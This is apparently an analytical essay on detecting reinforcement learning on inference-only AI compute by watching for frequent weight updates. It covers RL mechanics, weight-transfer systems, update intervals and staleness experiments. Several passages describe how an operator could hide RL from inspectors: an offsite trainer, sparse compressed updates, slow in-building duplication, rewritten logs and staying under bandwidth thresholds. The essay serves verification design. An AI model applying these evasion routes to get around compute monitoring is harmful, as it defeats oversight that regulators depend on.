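# Frequent weight updates as a sign of reinforcement learning on inference clusters

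## Why does reinforcement learning blur the line between training and inference?

A large language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Training uses computing power to change these weights. Inference, the everyday running of a finished model, uses it to compute answers from the weights without changing them. Several proposals for governing AI rely on this difference to let a country or company keep running the models it already has while stopping it from making stronger ones.

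Reinforcement learning (RL) blurs the line between training and inference because it is a form of training that usually spends most of its machine time on inference. The model attempts tasks by generating text, which is inference. A program or a person then scores the attempts, and the scores guide changes to the model's weights. A data center generating attempts for an RL run therefore looks much like one answering customers. An outside monitor might still be able to tell them apart, because the machines in an RL run need new weights repeatedly, which machines answering customers mostly don't.

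### One step of reinforcement learning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass runs the tokens through every layer of the model to compute a probability for each possible next token. Inference consists only of repeated forward passes. After each pass, the software picks one token and adds it to the text, until the answer is complete.

Training adds two operations, a backward pass and an optimizer update. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would improve or worsen the result. The optimizer update then moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the result. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes about four more. Training also takes more memory, because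 the machines must store a gradient for each weight and, with the most common optimizers, two running averages as well. When many machines train one model together, they must combine their gradients before each update, which requires sending one another amounts of data comparable to the size of the model.

In RL, the model writes its training data during training, whereas pre-training, the first phase, uses existing text. For example, a 1 TB model, with roughly half a trillion weights at two bytes each, might be learning to fix software bugs. The model being trained is called the policy. Each RL step begins with a batch of prompts, in this case bug descriptions. Rollout workers, which are machines that run the policy without computing gradients, generate several attempts at each bug, say eight. Each attempt is called a rollout. It may be a page of reasoning or, if the model works as an agent,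 hours of running commands and reading the results. A test program then gives each rollout a 1 if the fix works and a 0 if it fails.

Suppose two of the eight pass. The average score is 0.25, and each rollout's advantage is its own score minus that average: +0.75 for the two that passed, −0.25 for the six that failed. The rollouts and their advantages go to the trainer, the machines that compute gradients and change the weights. In the simplest version the trainer computes

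g = (1/8) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is one of the eight rollouts, Aᵢ is its advantage, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the policy gives that rollout. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the rollout more likely. Moving the weights along g makes successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. The operator delivers the resulting policy version to the rollout workers (a weight update), and the next step begins.

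The formula gives the right direction only if the rollouts came from the same policy that the trainer is about to update. Rollouts from an older version contain mistakes that the policy may have stopped making and miss the ones it has started to make. Training on rollouts from the current version is on-policy, and training on rollouts from an older version or another model is off-policy. A trainer can partly correct for old rollouts by weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, but these ratios become erratic as the two versions diverge. Operators therefore update the weights on the rollout workers often. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the verification of inference, puts the usual interval at a few minutes.

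With a step every five minutes, the 1 TB model goes through 288 versions a day. Sending the whole model each time would mean 288 TB a day to every copy. Sending only a compressed update, 2% of the model or 20 GB, reduces that to about 5.8 TB. A company serving a chatbot doesn't need this traffic, because it has tested one particular model, its customers have built products around how that model behaves, and the day's conversations don't change the weights.

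### The inference-only bargain

The fullest version of the bargain is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic unit of computing work, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Within those limits, runs above 10²² need inspectors' approval, and smaller runs need no permission.

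In return, chip owners may keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a service that should continue, and they see this permission as a reason for countries to join. But any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips used as the standard measure) must be in a declared facility, where inspectors check what the chips are doing. If the inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. An inspector who cannot tell RL from serving therefore has to choose between tolerating hidden training and closing down a lawful business.

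*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the same form of bargain, in which monitored chips may run existing models but may not do large-scale training. A cloud company or a national regulator could strike a smaller bargain of this kind with a single customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) already suggested that cloud providers watch for signs of training by large customers who have declared that they are not training models. An inference-only allocation is capacity that someone receives on condition that they use it to run trained models and not to train them.

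As of early December 2026, no treaty, statute or published export rule appears to permit inference while restricting training. The most recent test case is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to data centers that will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau says it is concerned about computing that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and it doesn't distinguish between the two. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the license requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters and whether the computing supplied reaches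 the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The rule would cover a data center running a finished chatbot for a Chinese company as well as one training a new model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications under the November rule case by case, as it has done since January for certain chip exports to China and Macau under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An individual license could carry a condition about inference, and outsiders might never learn of it because US law keeps licensing files confidential.

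Existing rules that single out training place duties on the developer of a large model and don't restrict whether a given machine is used for training or inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes: the EU's AI Act, which presumes a systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; a US executive order, since revoked, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶; and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code. All three are based on the compute used to train a model and do not address inference. They also rely on developers' own figures, which none of these jurisdictions has an independent technical means of checking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Whether weight updates could expose RL therefore matters for designing a new rule, but no existing rule depends on the answer for its enforcement.

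### Why the proposals expect a physical difference

To enforce an inference-only rule, an inspector must be able to distinguish training from inference, preferably without reading the customer's code or conversations. The inspector might be able to do this by observing how the machines run. Heim and colleagues assumed that each kind of work has characteristic features that software can learn to recognize. They expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, with a fairly constant load, regular patterns of communication between machines and little traffic with the outside world.

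Scher and colleagues argue that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth than inference, so slow cables between machines would prevent training but still allow inference. Their draft would let the inspecting body impose such limits. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives about 400 GB per second for the fast links between server racks. It estimates that an average Google rack, with the power of about 100 H100s, takes in only about 20 KB of text per second, a rate twenty million times lower. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that bandwidth limits separate training from inference. The monitoring design in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is meant, among other things, to distinguish the two.

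Another idea is to separate training from inference in the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inference-only chips and rates the idea as medium feasibility, with a horizon of one to four years. Companies already sell chips specialized for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia. Some of these could easily be used for training, so future chips would have to be designed to perform poorly at training.

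### What a rollout worker does not do

Each of these methods depends on gradients, or on the memory and traffic that gradients require. A rollout worker runs no backward pass, stores no optimizer averages and pools no gradients with its neighbors. It takes in prompts and sends out text. Cables too slow for sharing gradients are fast enough for text, and a chip that can't run a backward pass could still do rollouts well. An inference-only chip that worked exactly as designed could not be used for pre-training but could still do most of the work of RL.

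A monitor would have a fair chance of recognizing the trainer, because it runs backward passes, but the trainer need not be in the same building as the rollout workers. The workers send it scored text and it sends back weights, and neither exchange needs the dense wiring of a pre-training cluster. Scher and colleagues treat machines as one networked cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Delivering the full 1 TB model within five minutes takes about 27 gigabits per second, just over that threshold, but delivering the compressed 20 GB update takes only about 0.5. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that inspectors would very probably know of all the large clusters, while a cheater might have small data centers that nobody monitors. A trainer needs only a small site if someone else's machines, or the cheater's own declared ones,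 generate the rollouts.

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's weights, and it explicitly includes reinforcement learning. By any sensible reading, a cluster generating rollouts for such a process is taking part in a training run. In practice, this is hard to detect because the instruments the draft relies on would correctly classify the cluster's work as inference.

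In early 2024, Heim and colleagues thought providers could likely recognize large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference. They left out RL, which they placed under "enhancement", a stage in which developers refine a trained model on a smaller dataset. The omission was understandable then, but by June 2025 *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) credited RL with the progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A monitoring scheme that detects pre-training but not RL now misses one of the main ways models improve.

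### The hypothesis

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the inference checks prototyped so far would probably do little against RL. It also identifies a weakness that could help detect RL, which is that the developer has to keep uploading new versions of the model to the inference servers. The hypothesis is that these repeated weight updates are the only thing rollout workers need that ordinary servers do not. If that is right, a monitor who sees them arriving at an inference-only allocation has good reason to suspect RL, even without seeing the trainer. Heim and colleagues described an early version of this idea in 2024, when they noted that the volume and timing of data entering and leaving a cluster could show whether machines outside it had taken part in a training run.

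Raw data volumes suggest that reinforcement learning would be easier to detect in incoming traffic (ingress) than in outgoing traffic. A 20 GB update spread evenly over five minutes comes to about 67 MB per second, more than 3,000 times the rate at which text flows into an average rack on the Google estimate. In the other direction, a thousand rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes per token, make 40 MB of text per step, one five-hundredth of the update.

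A monitor would also get many chances to detect a weight update. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing model in about 28 hours. With one update every five minutes, that is about 340 updates. Chips are seldom that busy when generating text, so a real run would take longer and, at the same pace, involve more updates.

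All of these figures depend on the five minutes and the 2%, and an operator trying to hide reinforcement learning would try to change both. The signal weakens if a policy can learn from rollouts that are hours or days old, or if updates can be made too small to distinguish from ordinary traffic. It also weakens if honest companies load new weights onto their servers so often that one more delivery isn't evidence of training.

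## How do new weights reach the rollout workers, and how often?

A monitor can detect weight updates only if they cross a link it watches. Whether they do depends on how the operator divides training and text generation among the chips.

### Shared chips and separate pools

The simplest layout uses the same chips for training and for generating rollouts, so the new weights barely have to move. The chips generate a batch of rollouts, stop, compute gradients, update the weights and go back to generating. In slime, an open-source RL framework, the training and generating programs run side by side on each chip, and the training program passes the generating program a pointer of about 64 bytes to a block of weights already in memory. According to *Efficient RL Training*, an engineering account of slime, this hand-over takes 7 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, down from 60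 seconds before slime's developers optimized it.

Hardly any of this would be visible on a cable leaving the building. But in this layout a monitor doesn't need to see the update, because the backward pass runs on the chips being inspected, which also hold the gradients and optimizer averages that inspectors already look for.

In the other layout, the trainer and the rollout workers run on separate chips connected by a network. The workers can then generate the next batch of rollouts while the trainer learns from the last one. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, found that every library with real overlap between generation and training kept them on separate chips.

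Separate chips can be much faster. *LlamaRL* (2025), a paper from Meta, timed both layouts on 1,024 H100s with a 405-billion-parameter model. A step took 635.8 seconds on shared chips and between 59.5 and 240.8 seconds on separate ones. The fastest setting also generated text at lower numerical precision, so not all of its speedup came from the layout. *PEARL* (2026) describes separate pools as increasingly common in industry.

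Operators divide chips between the two pools differently. Meta gave each pool half of its 1,024 chips, some systems give the trainer the larger share, and others put most of their chips on rollouts. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, describes a split of two to three inference chips for every training chip. In a test on software tasks in *PEARL*, rollouts had four times as many chips as training and still took 81.8% of the running time. If an operator with a split like that put only the rollout workers on an inference-only allocation, most of the run's chips would be there.

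Some layouts fall in between. The experiments in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) fit both pools into one server with eight chips, two for training and six for generating. New weights never leave the server, so a monitor on the network outside would miss them, even though two of the chips run backward passes. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system at Alibaba, in which groups of servers switch between the two jobs as demand changes. Switching to training takes about 8.5 seconds and switching back about 3.5. One of the eight groups did rollout work throughout the period charted in the paper, so an inspector who sampled only that group would have found no training.

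The hard case for a monitor is a trainer that runs entirely outside the monitored machines. Its weight updates must reach those machines over a network.

### One update in order

*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a full update in unusual detail. Yao and He, who work at the data company Snowflake, trained a 125-billion-parameter model to fix software. The trainer used one eight-chip server, and the rollout workers used three more to run six copies of the model.

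To fit the model in memory, each training chip holds only a slice of every layer, arranged to suit training. The serving software uses different names and groupings for the weights. After each step, the trainer therefore reassembles one layer at a time, converts it and sends it in pieces of at most 1 GiB. The pieces are small because a serving chip has little spare memory. In an early configuration, all six copies crashed at the first update because it needed a 4.8 GiB buffer and only 3.3 GiB was free. The trainer skips what RL doesn't change, such as a 95 GiB lookup table, which leaves about 260 GB to send.

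The workers have to stop generating before they can change weights safely. *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, by Hao, Hegde and colleagues, describes three ways to do this in vLLM, an open-source program that many operators use for both serving and rollouts. The operator can abort the requests in progress, wait for them to finish, or pause them and resume after the update. Waiting is a poor choice when a rollout lasts hours. When one copy of the model spans many chips, they must all stop at the same point, because they exchange data on every forward pass and if one stops early the others hang. PipelineRL, one of the libraries in the Hugging Face survey, shortens the pause to between 1 and 10 milliseconds by swapping the weights between one token and the next.

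The sender then transfers the new weights to the rollout workers, which load them. Each worker keeps only the part it needs (unless the sender has already split the weights), often converts it to a lower precision, and copies it over the old weights.

While generating, a model caches attention results for every token it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. After an update, the cached results are out of date because they were computed with the old weights. An operator can keep them and accept a mixture of versions, or discard them. The Laguna developers discard them at every update, so no rollout mixes cached results from different versions. The model then has to reprocess the whole text of each unfinished rollout before continuing it. With hundreds of long rollouts in progress, this would produce a burst of prompt processing without any new requests,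 which is unusual for a chatbot.

Then generation resumes. In Yao and He's tests, 15 to 18 seconds passed between sending the first piece and the restart. The network could deliver all 260 GB to a receiving server in about 0.7 seconds. Gathering, converting and loading the weights took up most of the rest.

### Broadcast, direct transfer and shared storage

Operators have three main ways of moving the weights, and each leaves different traces.

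Broadcast is the default in most of the libraries that Hugging Face surveyed. One or a few training chips send the complete model to every chip in the rollout pool, and each receiving chip keeps only its own part. This wastes a lot of traffic with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. Operators usually spread the experts over many chips. LMSYS, a research group that works on the SGLang serving software, calculates in *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* that with experts spread over 32 chips, each chip receives about 32 times what it keeps. A broadcast therefore shows up as a heavy burst of traffic on every machine at once. It also requires a fixed set of participants. In vLLM, the set-up call gives each worker the trainer's network address and the total number of participants, both of which would be useful to an inspector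 with access to the logs.

Direct transfer, usually called RDMA (remote direct memory access), lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor or operating system. Many training chips send at once, and each rollout chip receives only its own part of the weights. Licker, Hu and colleagues (*fabric-lib*, 2025) built a version at the AI search company Perplexity in which the trainer writes directly into the inference chips' memory, without involving the software on the receiving machines. An inspector who relied on those machines' operating-system logs could miss the transfer entirely, but counters on the network cards and switches would still record the bytes.

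Even a direct transfer usually involves calls to the server. In the LMSYS design, the training side sends calls to pause the server, then finish processing the new weights, record a new version number and resume. vLLM has its own start, update and finish calls, and accepts them over the web only if the operator puts the server in development mode. An inspector could check for that setting on a machine supposed to serve customers.

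I would not put much weight on such checks if the operator is hostile, though.

Logs don't prove much, because the operator writes them and can rewrite open-source software. The presence of weight-update code doesn't prove much either. The Laguna developers, for example, use one in-house program for customer traffic, evaluations and RL rollouts.

With shared storage, the trainer writes the new model to a disk or cloud store and the workers read it from there. This is slow, taking several minutes for a 1 TB model according to LMSYS. *Laminar* (2025) reports that a single 4 GB piece of a model takes about 8 seconds to pack into a file and another 10 to 20 seconds to move over an ordinary network. But storage works over long distances, and Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) names training across several data centers as a common use.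 A cheater with a trainer at another site would probably choose a method like this. It leaves timestamped files and a series of large downloads, which look like those of a server loading a model for customers.

The machines need not download the weights at the same time, either. In *RLBoost* (2025), a system that runs rollouts on spare cloud machines, each machine fetches the latest weights for itself. *Laminar* keeps incoming weights in the ordinary memory of the rollout machines, which pass them on to one another. An operator could use this design to bring a single copy into the building slowly, duplicate it inside, and interrupt the chips only for the final load. Traffic on the incoming link would no longer spike regularly, but the link would still have to carry the terabyte.

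A monitor is much less likely to confuse weight updates with ordinary serving at the boundary of the cluster than on the fast network inside it. Ordinary serving can fill the internal network because many companies process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another, and have to move the cached attention state between them. Licker and colleagues use the same library for that transfer as for weight updates. Across the boundary, a chatbot's customers mostly send and receive text.

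### How long a full update takes

The fastest systems now transfer a trillion-parameter model's weights in seconds. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, by Hao, Hegde and colleagues, reports one of the largest tests, which used 384 chips.

| Model and size of one copy as sent | Hardware (trainer + rollout workers) | Date | Time for one update | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
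| Kimi K2, about 1 TB | 256 + 128 chips | October 2025 | 1.2 s, direct | Licker and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, about 1 TB | 32 + 32 servers of eight H100s | April 2026 | 53.3 s by broadcast, 7.2 s direct | LMSYS |
| Kimi K2, about 2 TB | 32 + 16 servers of eight H100s | August 2026 | 7.53 s, direct | Hao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2, 1.6 TB | 8 + 4 servers of eight H200s | August 2026 | 86.1 s by broadcast, 3.9 s direct | Prime Intellect |
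| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 260 GB | 1 + 3 servers of eight B200s | October 2026 | 15–18 s by broadcast | Yao and He |

These times aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS starts timing after generation has stopped, while Prime Intellect includes the wait for it to stop. That wait can be most of the delay. Prime Intellect's first direct version took 9.3 seconds, partly because the chips checked only once every 32 rounds whether all of them were ready to pause. Checking every round cut the time to 3.9 seconds.

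Kimi K2 appears at two sizes because the weights can be converted to a lower precision either by the trainer before it sends them or by the workers after they receive them. Converting before sending halves the traffic.

Faster transfer methods do little to reduce the volume of data. Direct transfer removes the duplicates that a broadcast sends within the cluster, but every copy of the model still needs a complete set of new weights. In the test by Hao and colleagues, each update sent 7.9 TB to four copies of about 2 TB each. Prime Intellect measured about 2.2 times the theoretical minimum volume of data arriving at each inference chip, because the system sent some weights in a less compact form.

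A faster transfer shortens the interruption. If a step lasts five minutes, an update of 86.1 seconds takes up 29% of it, and one of 3.9 seconds takes up 1.3%. A monitor who looks for regular dips in chip activity or power use therefore has much less to find than a year or two ago, but counting bytes on the network works almost as well as before.

The fast results also depend on the trainer being close by. Hao and colleagues reached 1,049 GB per second in total, more than 300 times the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft treats two groups of machines as one cluster. An operator with a hidden trainer across town would not have such a link, so the weights would take minutes or hours to arrive.

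### How often updates arrive

Prime Intellect reports steps of under five minutes for GLM-5, a model about the same size as GLM-5.2, on 28 servers with eight H200s each, updating the weights after every step. The running example of one update every five minutes is therefore realistic for a large model on a well-tuned system, though it is not typical of every task that developers now train models to do.

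How often the weights update usually depends on how long the rollouts take to generate. Hugging Face estimates that one H100 running a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 14 minutes to generate a batch of 512 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each. At 32,000 tokens each, the batch takes 3.7 hours, or about 28 minutes on eight chips. Adding chips helps only up to a point, since a batch may have to wait for its slowest rollout. Agent rollouts also include time spent running commands and waiting for results.

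Yao and He's software-fixing run averaged 22.4 minutes per step, even with rollouts capped at 131,072 tokens. The trainer was busy for about 17 of those minutes and waited for rollouts for the rest.

Wang and colleagues trained models to build whole software repositories from a written description, and their training steps took even longer. With the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, 48 steps took 75.4 hours, or about 94 minutes each. Most tasks in that run had at least one rollout that lasted four hours or more. A smaller model, with 122 billion parameters, took 16.1 hours for 12 steps, and the system sent out new weights only after every third step, or about once every four hours.

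They did this for efficiency, not to hide anything. When they sent new weights after every step and adjusted the queue of rollouts to keep average staleness the same, the 12 steps took 17.9 hours. The Laguna developers also skip updates, sending new weights after every second step. A monitor therefore can't assume that new weights are sent after every RL step. An operator with a reason to hide might skip many more updates, though how many depends on how well a policy learns from old rollouts.

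Slower updates give a monitor fewer chances to spot them. A thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit for further training in 28 hours. That is enough time for about 340 updates at one every five minutes, 75 at Yao and He's pace, or seven at one every four hours. Seven updates could be hard to distinguish from routine maintenance by timing alone.

### The traffic from full updates

In the running example, each copy of the model receives 1 TB of new weights every 300 seconds, an average of about 3.3 GB per second. MIRI estimates the token traffic of an inference node with 72 GPUs at roughly 1.4 MB per second. If the node runs one copy of the model, its weight traffic is about 2,400 times its token traffic. The comparison is conservative, because MIRI's figure is 70 times the estimate for an average Google rack.

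In Yao and He's run, each of the six copies also received far more data than it wrote. Each received 260 GB every 22.4 minutes, an average of 193 MB per second, and wrote about 2,850 tokens per second, which is about 11 KB per second at four bytes per token.

Slower steps reduce the average but don't bring it near the level of text:

| Time between full 1 TB updates | Average per copy | Multiple of MIRI's token traffic | Link needed for one copy |
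|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 GB/s | 2,400 | 27 gigabits/s |
| 22.4 minutes | 744 MB/s | 530 | 6 gigabits/s |
| 94 minutes | 177 MB/s | 127 | 1.4 gigabits/s |
| 4 hours | 69 MB/s | 50 | 0.6 gigabits/s |

In the last column, only the five-minute pace exceeds the MIRI draft's 25-gigabit threshold. For long agent tasks, an operator could send full, uncompressed updates to one copy of the model over a link well below that threshold, then duplicate the weights inside the building. Capping the link's bandwidth would therefore not stop this kind of RL, but metering it would still show at least fifty times the traffic that text could account for.

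Outgoing traffic may also give the monitor evidence of reinforcement learning. Yao and He found that tiny numerical differences between the trainer's and the rollout workers' programs often sent the same token to different experts, which caused about 96% of the mismatch between the two. Their workers therefore return a list of the experts used for every token, at 960 bytes per token. For a batch of 39 million tokens, the lists take up about 37 GB, compared with about 160 MB for the text. Chatbot customers have no use for such lists. But an operator could leave them out and accept the mismatch, and models without experts don't need them, so their absence wouldn't rule out reinforcement learning.

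All these margins assume full updates. If the operator sent only the compressed 20 GB update every four hours, the average rate would be about 1.4 MB per second, the same as MIRI's figure for the text.

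## How old can the rollout workers' weights be before learning suffers?

An operator who wants to hide RL can send new weights less often, but the rollout workers then generate more of the training data with an out-of-date policy. Most RL systems keep the workers' policy within a few versions of the latest one. Experiments from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that it can lag by hundreds of updates with little harm to learning, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and short coding problems.

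### Why old rollouts mislead the trainer

Suppose a policy fixes bugs by either patching the faulty function or rewriting it. An old version did each half the time, while the current version patches 90% of the time. About 50 of every 100 rollouts from the old version are rewrites, compared with about 10 from the current version. A trainer that treats the old rollouts as current gives rewriting five times its proper weight, and much of each update goes toward correcting behavior that the policy has mostly stopped producing.

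The correction mentioned earlier multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by an importance ratio:

r = π_now(token | preceding text) / π_old(token | preceding text)

Here π_old is the version that generated the token. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for patches and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for rewrites. The 50 patches then count as 90 and the 50 rewrites as 10, which is the mix the current version would produce.

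The correction is right on average, but it becomes noisier as the versions differ more. If the old version chose some approach 1% of the time and the current one chooses it half the time, the ratio is 50. A batch of 100 old rollouts contains about one example of that approach on average, and the correction counts it 50 times. The next batch may contain none or three, so the gradient varies widely between batches.

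Long rollouts make this much worse, because the ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 at each token multiplies to about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 multiplies to about 0.00004. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the standard algorithm in most of the experiments below, avoids these extremes by correcting each token separately. This leaves some bias, because the correction for each token ignores how likely the current policy would have been to write the text before it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that GRPO did worse under a large lag on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and that a correction based on the preceding text helped.

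### What clipping does

GRPO also clips the ratios, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. For each token, the trainer maximizes the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A, where r is the ratio, clip(r) is the clipped ratio, and A is the rollout's advantage. When clip(r) × A is smaller, changing the token's probability doesn't change the result, so the token has no effect on the gradient.

Take a token to which the old version gave a probability of 0.50, with the advantages from the earlier bug-fixing example (+0.75 for a rollout that passed, −0.25 for one that failed):

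| Probability now | Ratio | Advantage | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.1 | +0.75 | Trainer makes the token more likely |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | +0.75 | None, because it has already risen enough |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.25 | None, because it has already fallen enough |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | −0.25 | Trainer makes the token less likely |

Clipping therefore stops the trainer from pushing a token's probability further in a direction it has already moved a long way, but still lets the trainer reverse a mistake. The limit is loose because, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable*, it checks only the token that the old version chose and doesn't bound the other tokens' probabilities.

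Clipping is rare with fresh rollouts and more common with old ones. When Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for *Prosperity before Collapse*, clipping affected 0.05% of tokens with fresh rollouts and 1.22% with rollouts at least 256 updates old. They also examined 90 million tokens from a smaller model's run and found that the ratios had moved most where the model had been least certain what to write next. Although few tokens were clipped, many of them were words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which start or connect steps of reasoning, so clipping was discarding some of the most useful parts of the data.

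Without clipping, the model at first learned much more from the same stale rollouts, sometimes as much as from fresh ones, but then training collapsed. The stale rollouts evidently still contained most of what the policy needed to learn, and GRPO used them poorly.

### How to count staleness

Staleness is the number of policy versions between the weights that generated a rollout and the weights being trained on it, but some studies count optimizer updates as versions and others count RL steps. A trainer usually splits each batch of rollouts into several parts and updates the weights after each part, so one RL step contains several optimizer updates. The rollout workers receive at most the last of these versions. Zheng and colleagues use four updates per step, while *Laminar* uses 16. A staleness of 256 updates is therefore 64 steps in Zheng and colleagues' setup but would be 16 in *Laminar*'s.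 A lag of three versions in *Laminar* is about 48 optimizer updates, so the gap between ordinary practice and the extreme experiments is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.

The time between weight updates is only one source of staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides staleness into the lag that builds up while a worker generates a rollout and the lag that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. If a worker starts a rollout with version 100 of the weights and finishes when the trainer has reached version 103, and the trainer uses it at version 108, the rollout is eight versions old, with three versions of lag from generation and five from waiting.

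In Li and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the avoidable lag came from waiting. When the workers produced rollouts faster than the trainer could use them, the backlog and the waiting lag grew together, while the generation lag stayed fairly steady. The researchers then discarded surplus rollouts, choosing those that had waited longest or whose text the current policy had moved furthest away from. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 18.7% over the unfiltered system in the same running time. The filtered system also matched synchronous RL, in which the trainer and the workers wait for each other, with 47.1% less GPU time.

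An operator trying to hide reinforcement learning could use the same method. Clearing the backlog makes the data fresher without adding weight traffic, so the operator could wait longer between updates.

### Lags of up to eight versions

Large production systems keep staleness low. In *Laminar*, tested with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on up to 1,024 GPUs, staleness was typically under 3 and never above 4. The 7-billion-parameter model learned about 1.77 times as fast as with the best competing system, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 1.59 times as fast. These figures measure running time, so the higher speed could hide a small drop in how much the model learned from each rollout.

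Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a loss directly in *DORA*. Their system, which the Chinese company Meituan used to train a model of about 560 billion parameters, runs several policy versions at once and limits staleness to three versions. In the logs of one experiment, rollouts from the current version passed 58.9% of the time and rollouts one version old passed 55.6%. The gap disappeared when they compared problems of similar difficulty. Among the easiest, for example, both groups passed 86.55% of the time. They attribute the overall gap to hard problems taking longer to answer, which makes it more likely that the trainer has produced a new version by the time the answer is ready.

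That explanation is plausible, since the older rollouts were about 47% longer at the median. But the comparison by difficulty is weak evidence for it. Hu and colleagues appear to have sorted the problems by pass rate, the same quantity they compared, so the gap would have shrunk within each group whatever its cause. Pass rates also measure only how well the old version did the task, and a trainer could still learn less from its rollouts.

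Two other results from the same work are more convincing. In the part of training that Hu and colleagues measured, the policy improved by about 0.11 percentage points per step, so a version three steps old should be about a third of a percentage point worse. DORA's rewards also stayed close to those of synchronous training over 100 steps with a 32-billion-parameter model. A simpler system that lagged by one version ended with lower rewards, so the number of versions a system lags isn't the only thing that matters.

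Problems become visible at a lag of about eight. Li and colleagues varied the maximum lag during the first 400 steps of training and found that larger lags slowed early learning, most clearly at eight. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) increased the number of updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16 on another 8-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell with all three algorithms tested, even though 80–95% of the tokens still passed the paper's test for being effectively on-policy. *BAPO* (2025) reports that, as staleness rises, training becomes less stable and the policy stops trying varied answers sooner.

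Yang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, sending new weights to the workers after every step in one run and every eight steps in another. With updates after every step, the benchmark score stayed near 0.30. With updates every eight steps, it peaked near 0.34 and then collapsed to about 0.14 by step 449.

Part of the mismatch in such a model arises because the trainer's and the workers' programs can send a token to different experts even when their weights are the same, as in Yao and He's run. To address both this and the effect of old weights, Yang and colleagues replayed the workers' choice of experts in the trainer and tightened the clipping range for the tenth of tokens with the largest mismatch. For a token with twice the mismatch needed to fall in that group, the range shrinks to a fifth of its usual width, so an upper limit of 1.2 would become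 1.04. With both changes, the best score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 35.83% with weight updates after every step and 34.79% with updates after every eighth step.

### Trading learning speed for fewer updates

A lag of eight updates can be harmless in one run and ruinous in another, partly because the learning rates differ. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the total distance between the old weights and the current ones harms training. Twice as many updates of half the size cover about the same distance.

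Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They sent new weights to the workers every 8, 16 or 32 optimizer updates and tried four learning rates with each interval. Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the two:

interval × learning rate ≤ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶: all runs stable

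interval × learning rate ≥ 3.2 × 10⁻⁶: all runs collapsed

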